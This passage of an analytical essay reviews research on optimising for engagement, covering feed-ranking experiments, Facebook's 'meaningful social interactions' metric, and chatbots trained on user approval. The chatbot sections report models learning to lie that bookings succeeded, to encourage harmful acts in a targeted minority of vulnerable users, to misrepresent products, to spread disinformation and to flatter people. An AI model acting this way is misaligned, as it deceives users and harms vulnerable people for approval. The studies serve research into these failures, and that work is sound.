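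The researchers describe their result as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But their 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, whereas the 2.1 degrees measures warmth towards the other party alone. Some of the change in the gap came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 degrees. The six-month experiment therefore had a smaller effect on how people felt about their opponents than the ten-day one, though the difference is within the shorter experiment's uncertainty.

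The evidence for an effect is also weaker than the sample size suggests, because the researchers had ten primary outcomes. If these were independent and none had really changed, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect of this kind, which makes a real effect more likely.

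Most of the other outcomes did not change significantly, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between the parties and support for partisan violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Users' reports of positive experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD. Add News, which had the largest effect on polarisation, also reduced these reports the most, by 0.068 SD. The ranking that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation almost as much, without a significant fall in reported positive experiences.

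Active time fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, by less than half a minute a day in each case. The team titled its announcement *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which is true of X but not of the other two sites. The increase on X suggests that its ordinary ranking didn't maximise the time these users spent there. One alternative ranking, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X.

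The researchers expect the effect would be larger if a platform made such changes for everyone, because the extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, and gave politicians and journalists no reason to post differently. Nobody has yet tested this on a whole platform.

William Brady and colleagues had more control over what people saw because they ran their experiment on Bluesky, a social network where outsiders can build their own feeds (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). According to Northwestern University (2026), they recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky during the 2024 election. For eight weeks, each person had an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which limited posts from extreme and very prolific users and favoured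 constructive discussion.

The engagement-ranked feed contained 13–17% more toxic content than the chronological one. But only 13.6% of participants engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A feed that learns from engagement may therefore reflect the tastes of a small minority.

After the election, the engagement-ranked feed reduced people's enjoyment of Bluesky. The diversified feed maintained or improved it, even though people found its individual posts slightly less enjoyable. A company that chose between the feeds by asking people about one post at a time would have picked the one that made Bluesky less enjoyable overall. The feeds had no detectable effect on how extreme people's political views were, but Brady and colleagues had designed the experiment to detect effects of about 0.2 SD, so it could easily have missed one as small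 as those in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

Users can also be satisfied with a feed that misinforms them. Jason Burton and colleagues found this in an online experiment, which the University of Copenhagen describes in *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. First, 500 people voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on these topics before and after reading "feeds" of three posts.

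When readers saw posts that their own political side had approved, their beliefs became more polarised and less accurate than under any other ranking, yet they rated these posts as more insightful. A company that relied on readers' ratings to choose a ranking would therefore have favoured the one that left their beliefs least accurate. A ranking designed to make the group's judgements more accurate succeeded, and one that favoured posts with approval from both sides increased agreement in some cases. However, reading three posts in a survey is very different from using a real platform for months, and selecting only what one's own side approves is cruder than predicting engagement, as platforms do.

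### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to adopt a broader objective for its main feed in 2018. In December 2017, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had argued that people benefit from interacting with others on the site, especially close friends, and that broadcasting status updates isn't enough. The following month, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

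The company also wanted to address a decline in user activity. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Metz, a CNN reporter, describes similar documents, according to which Facebook drew up the plan quickly that December in response to the decline.

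To pursue this goal, Facebook measured how much interaction each post produced and arranged the feed to encourage more of it. An internal system gave one point for a like; five for a reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation; and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

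That autumn, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed. At five points a share and 30 points a comment, and without the multipliers, the post would have earned 545,000 points, the same as 545,000 likes.

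The change worked by Facebook's business measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. The effects on users' satisfaction were small. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, the share of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%. In other surveys about satisfaction with the feed and its relevance, the changes were barely significant or not significant. Hagey and Horwitz report that in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

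Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people, comparing those who had the new ranking with a group that had kept the old one for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Both groups were still using Facebook, so the survey couldn't show whether Facebook itself affected well-being. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) studied Facebook use rather than ranking in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigning some people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The well-being of those who left improved and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment, as one might expect if they had been using it more than they wanted to.

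An average can also hide effects on a minority. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, may react to a feed full of diet videos differently from most people.

Facebook's researchers were collecting reports that the new ranking had made public content angrier. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they had reasons to blame Facebook for their tone. BuzzFeed, whose traffic had fallen, also had a reason to blame Facebook. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions, and said research showed that some partisan divisions in "our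 society" had been growing for decades.

The angrier posts are compatible with the null result on well-being, because people in the holdout group would have seen them too.

Facebook had broadened its goal, but its metric was still a count of engagement. It gave points for interactions without distinguishing condolences from a quarrel. Only the multipliers for relationships reflected much of the original purpose, and they seem to have worked. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But the harm from heavily weighting comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

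Improving the metric also began to conflict with the goal it was meant to serve. Facebook's data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare or comment on. Early tests on posts about health and civic issues reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to her memo, Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the MSI score partly to improve people's well-being, and two years later a fall in the score was a reason not to reduce false and divisive posts.

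In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. It had also tested signals that more directly separate good reactions from bad ones. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Another change, which used clicks on the button for dismissing a post, reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, and 4.3% more survey answers described posts as leading to useful political discussion.

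Using these signals is less ambitious than trying to improve people's well-being, but they capture information that a count of comments misses. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can, for example, reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but it is very hard to raise general well-being by changing a feed.

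## Assistants trained on immediate approval

A chatbot writes its own text, whereas a feed can only choose among posts people have already written. If raters reward false answers, training can therefore lead a chatbot to give more of them. Liang and colleagues, who modelled this problem with a shopper looking for a television, also tested it by training one version of a chatbot on feedback given before the outcome and another on feedback given after it.

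### A shopping adviser with and without hindsight

In the main task, a shopper with a particular requirement can buy one of three products or buy nothing. Each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all this information, but the shopper has to ask for it. As in the researchers' model, buying nothing has a utility of 0 and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays £500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs £400 gets 0.8.

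A larger language model provided the training feedback by playing shoppers and picking the better service from pairs of conversations. For one version of the chatbot, it based its choice on the conversations alone. For the other, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television turned out to have 8K resolution. Both versions started from the same model and learned by the same method, so comparing them is close to a fair test of the training objective.

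Simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate feedback, but their utility fell below zero. Both rose when the training used hindsight feedback instead. Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and courses.

They then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each version. Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price by choosing from a menu, and read replies that the chatbots had generated in advance. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to do. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

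| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The gap between the two chatbots' first ratings is small enough to be chance, so anyone relying on those ratings would have seen no difference. But people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings also did not correlate significantly with their utility, whereas the other chatbot's first ratings did. Training on immediate approval seems to have made approval a worse guide to whether the advice was good.

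The human test didn't include the original, untrained chatbot, so the evidence that immediate feedback made the advice worse, and not just less good than it could have been, comes from the simulations.

The damage hardly spread to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the version trained with hindsight 0.50. Liang and colleagues describe the 0.43 as a decline, but the improvement with hindsight is larger, which is surprising because that model was trained only on shopping.

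The chatbots were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might be more honest or more persuasive. The task was also unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because participants learned the outcome within minutes and it depended on a single fact about a product. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a career may wait years for the result and never know how much the advice contributed to it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture cause and effect over such a long process.

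### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Some consequences of a reply appear before the conversation ends, and developers can simulate these more easily than a purchase or a career. Wu and colleagues did this to train the assistant that asked questions before writing a program to split text into words. Their score for a whole conversation is:

Score = S − min(λT, 1) + J

Here S measures the success of the finished work, T is the amount of text, λ sets the penalty for length, and J is an AI judge's rating of the interaction from 0 to 1. The reward for a single reply is the average score across several simulated continuations of the conversation from that reply.

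The word-splitting example shows why later turns matter. A reward for immediate task success gave both replies zero, because the immediate code was wrong and the questions contained no code. With the terms for length and interaction added, the questions scored slightly higher than the code. They scored much higher once the reward included two or three more turns, because by then the assistant had used the user's answers to write a correct program.

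Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an AI assistant. Each person had at least eight turns with the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. People using the trained model gave their document one of the top scores 56.9% of the time, compared with 39.3% for those using the original. People using the trained model also finished 10.4% faster than those using the original and 15.6% faster than those using the instructed model.

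Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another found that the model with the instruction kept asking the same questions. None of these assistants had been trained on immediate rewards, which limits the human study in the same way as the headline figures from the simulations.

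The improvements on harder tasks were smaller in absolute terms. In simulated conversations, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% with the instructed model to 13% with one trained version, and the share of correct answers to mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But learning to ask questions for their later benefit also led it to ask more unnecessary ones, and it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

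### Learning which users to please

Both experiments had an independent record of success, such as the list of product features or a reference solution. Most chatbot conversations have no such record, and the developer may learn only whether the user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train directly on those clicks.

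They started with a model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated behaviour more likely, and the process started again. There were four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
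|---|---|
| A user wants support for something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

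The researchers first set up all the simulated users so that harmful replies could earn approval. Unsurprisingly, a model learns what its users reward, though this one did so within a few rounds despite its safety training. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with the unsure users is also unrealistic, because those who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

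In a second experiment, only 2% of users in the conversations about harmful behaviour rewarded encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell them apart, encouraging the 2% and advising the rest properly. The profiles of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed this clue.

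Such a chatbot would serve the average user well and leave them satisfied. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user) showed no difference between this model and the original, but these tests don't imitate the users who trigger the harmful replies. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

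Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on standard tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. The filtering often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather, which the filter didn't flag as harmful.

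These results all come from simulated users, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward such replies. The researchers found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

They also tried rewarding the model over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was no more common than with one or two steps. They still expect better long-horizon training methods to make manipulation more effective if the feedback stays the same. A longer horizon helped the shopping adviser because its rater learned something new about the outcome. If the rater learns nothing new, a longer horizon gives the chatbot more time to influence the rating.

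### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Companies also use language models to write for audiences, who show approval through purchases, votes or engagement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles to work from, and instructed them to stay truthful.

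Each model wrote competing versions of a text. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between them, and the model trained on the version the majority preferred. The characters came from popular films, according to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article about the experiment. The table shows the more successful method, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts for false or harmful content.

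| Text and model | Wins against the untrained model | False content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
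| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Success and false content both rose in five of the six rows. Both models' campaign statements also became more populist, and their posts encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often. A typical false claim was that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another, in a post about a bombing, put the number of deaths at 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

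Many of the increases are small. Assuming one pitch for each of the 1,024 products tested, the number of Qwen's pitches with misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. The number of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. For Llama, the number of posts with disinformation fell from about 80 to 57, so training for engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful.

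The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its abstract but come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. "Sales" here means how often the simulated audience preferred a pitch, not actual purchases.

El and Zou tested one result on people, who compared sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models and said which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. The simulated audience was a good guide to people's preferences between sales pitches, but El and Zou did not do a comparable test for votes or social media.

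GPT-4o detected too little false content to explain most of the trained models' success. Even if every Qwen post containing disinformation had won its comparison, the model would still have won about 55% of its other comparisons. A company that removed the false posts would probably keep most of the benefit. But it would have to look for them, because an audience that doesn't know the facts won't penalise a false claim.

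### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. When asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Flattering people was already against OpenAI's written guidelines for the assistant, as Fortune pointed out at the time.

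OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more detail about the training and the tests.

OpenAI already trained GPT-4o on several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

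An invented example shows how changes that look harmless when tested separately can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If a first change adds the click score with a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If a second change raises the weight to 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.10.

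The new objective was broader than the old one because it included an extra measure. That measure led to worse behaviour by giving users' immediate approval more influence over the total.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomised experiment seemed to like it. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, citing four employees, that these users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. They also report that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the model too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

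OpenAI confirms that some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a rival developer, had created a test for it in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable measurements over a few testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Users complained immediately. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

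OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was the late-March version, which had also been too sycophantic. Sam Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding.

The case supports the welfare claim more than the own-metric claim. In the tests, the flattering model did better on both approval and daily return, so choosing by retention would have led to the same mistake as choosing by thumbs-up clicks. The update was public for only a few days, so nobody knows whether people would have tired of it and used ChatGPT less. The complaints came from vocal users, who may not have been typical. OpenAI's account also doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because the other changes were released at the same time.

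### What OpenAI says it optimises for

After the episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback. Later that year, spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also pays attention to whether they return, because that shows the product is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". OpenAI has not published the weights on its reward signals or a measurement of long-term satisfaction that would let outsiders check these stated intentions.

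In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less agreeable, and some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

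In December Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes this as a choice to put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of ambitious research. The text of this Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) quotes a memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals". He gave the example of coming top of LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

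The same article says OpenAI had used such signals to train GPT-4o. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies, and the company trained the model on their choices. Staff called this method "local user preference optimization". Versions that relied heavily on this method did far better than expected on LM Arena. Daily use also rose, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" amount, though the article gives no figure.

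But people who worked on these versions said the versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. This is weak evidence for the ability claim, since training on approval apparently left the model about as capable as before. The tests measured answers to questions, and the article has no results for long tasks.

OpenAI told the reporters that it had since adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and safety systems. The reported memo is consistent with this, because a company can use user feedback more while guarding against its worst effects. But the memo shows that immediate approval was still a priority seven months after the failed update.

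GPT-4o also kept some devoted users. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers after the complaints about GPT-5, then announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. By then, according to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, perhaps 100,000 people. They valued a warmth they missed in newer models, so they would presumably have rated GPT-4o highly for long-term satisfaction as well.

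It's unclear whether OpenAI lost users by making ChatGPT less agreeable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. But early in 2026, Altman told staff that it was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's competitors were releasing new models throughout this period, so neither figure isolates the effect of the chatbot's tone.

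## What weeks of use do to learning, judgement and dependence

A chatbot can improve a person's work while they are using it but leave them less able to do the same work alone. It can also be pleasant company without making them less lonely. Ratings and return visits don't reveal either problem, so researchers have to measure users' skills and loneliness directly, preferably after some time has passed.

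### Practice scores and exam scores

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in Turkish high-school mathematics classes and published it in *PNAS* in 2025. Roughly 1,000 students practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or no chatbot. All of them then took an exam without help.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than with no chatbot, but exam scores were 17% lower. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) gives the exam results for both chatbots in standard deviations. The table compares each chatbot with no chatbot.

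| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −0.19 SD |
| Tutoring version | +127% | −0.01 SD |

Practice scores are the narrow metric here. A school can collect them immediately, and they normally indicate learning because a student has to work out an answer to get it right. A chatbot that supplies the answer raises the score without the student doing that work. The exam comes closer to measuring the real target, what students can do by themselves, although a single exam is only a proxy for lasting knowledge.

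A school comparing the two chatbots by practice scores would have picked the better one, but it would have wrongly concluded that the plain chatbot was better than nothing. Practice scores also overstated the benefit of the tutoring version. Students who used it more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) makes the same point, that the safeguards limited a loss but did not produce a gain.

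Some experiments from 2026 found a similar reversal. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's results in mathematics and reading but left them less persistent and less successful when they had to continue without it. Contractor and Reyes cite another experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without help.

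Contractor and Reyes's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). Their unaided essays a week later were also better, by 0.24 SD.

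Time may be one reason for the difference. Both groups in this experiment spent about the same time on the assignment, and the students with AI moved some of that time from writing to reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes sooner can stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examines this possibility with millions of records from a commercial learning platform, comparing problems that AI can easily solve with those it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that no other change affected these kinds of work differently.

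How students use AI may matter too. Most students who used it in Contractor and Reyes's experiment mainly asked for explanations. The 9% who had it do the work submitted better essays at first, but not a week later. That group was only about seven people if half the students had access, and students chose how to use it.

Chatbots designed as tutors have done well in other trials, but mostly on immediate measures. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* cites a university physics course in which students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that a tutoring model in UK classrooms helped pupils correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did, but leaves open whether those gains last. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) found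 in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* that a tutor for mathematical proofs improved students' homework. Like the Turkish practice scores, however, homework done with a tutor's help may not show how well students can work without it.

None of these experiments trained a chatbot to maximise practice scores. The two Turkish chatbots used the same model with different instructions, so comparing them shows the effect of designing a chatbot to give answers or to teach, not the effect of what the model was originally trained to do.

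### Advice that flatters

Unlike a student taking a mathematics exam, someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel may never find out whether the answer was good. They can still rate it, and training on such ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how common such flattery is and how it affects people.

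Researchers gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

In the most realistic of their three experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. The table shows how the two groups' answers differed on seven-point scales.

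| What participants reported | Difference with the flattering version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

In the other two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong. Flattery reduced willingness to repair these conflicts by 28% and 21%, compared with 10% for the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. Half of those who received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who did not.

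Flattery affected people's judgement about equally whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. Its effect also didn't differ significantly between participants who thought a person had written the reply and those who thought an AI had, even though they trusted the supposed AI less. Telling users that they are talking to a machine therefore seems unlikely to protect them.

The experiments included no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for. The harm is clearer in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had agreed that an apology was due.

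People rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. OpenAI's withdrawn update had likewise done better on user approval and daily return. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, before the chatbot's novelty could wear off.

### Wanting more while liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal.

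The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings outsiders can alter. From thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, they learned a "steering vector", a list of numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the model's internal activity partway through its calculations. They controlled the strength of the effect by multiplying the vector by a number λ. At λ = 1 the full vector is added, at λ = 0 the model behaves normally, and at λ = −1 relationship-seeking replies become less likely. In tests, users could not undo the steering by asking the chatbot to change its manner, though they often could when the researchers used written instructions instead.

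About 2,000 UK adults talked to a version with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful.

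A company that tested these versions in a single session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. It would still have picked the version that people found more engaging a month later, so the own-metric claim did not hold here. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed in a little over two more weeks, but the experiment ended before then.

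People with relationship-seeking versions, however, showed more signs of attachment. They were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and this difference widened over the month. They also reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. Their mood improved slightly more after each conversation, but that advantage shrank over time.

Kirk and colleagues found no matching benefit to health. A month of using relationship-seeking AI made a difference of 0.00 SD on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being, and 0.04 SD on a measure of loneliness and social connection. The 95% confidence intervals exclude benefits larger than 0.05 SD on the first measure and 0.10 SD on the second, so any benefit the experiment missed must be small. They also exclude harms larger than 0.05 SD and 0.02 SD, respectively.

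This is fairly good evidence that people can want more of something that isn't improving their lives, although some of the measures of wanting are weak. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. The researchers paid participants to turn up, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used a friendlier chatbot more by choice. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, but those with relationship-seeking versions were not, as a group, significantly more likely to do so than those with relationship-avoiding ones.

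Some participants also changed in ways the averages don't show. Over the month, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who also talked about their emotions, the estimate was one more for every 11.

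### Heavy use and assigned use

In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to communicate with a chatbot by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports that neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. The trial is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, but the randomised part did not find this. An earlier version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025), made claims about differences between the conditions that the revised abstract no longer supports.

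Worryingly, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not control how much anyone used it, and someone having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

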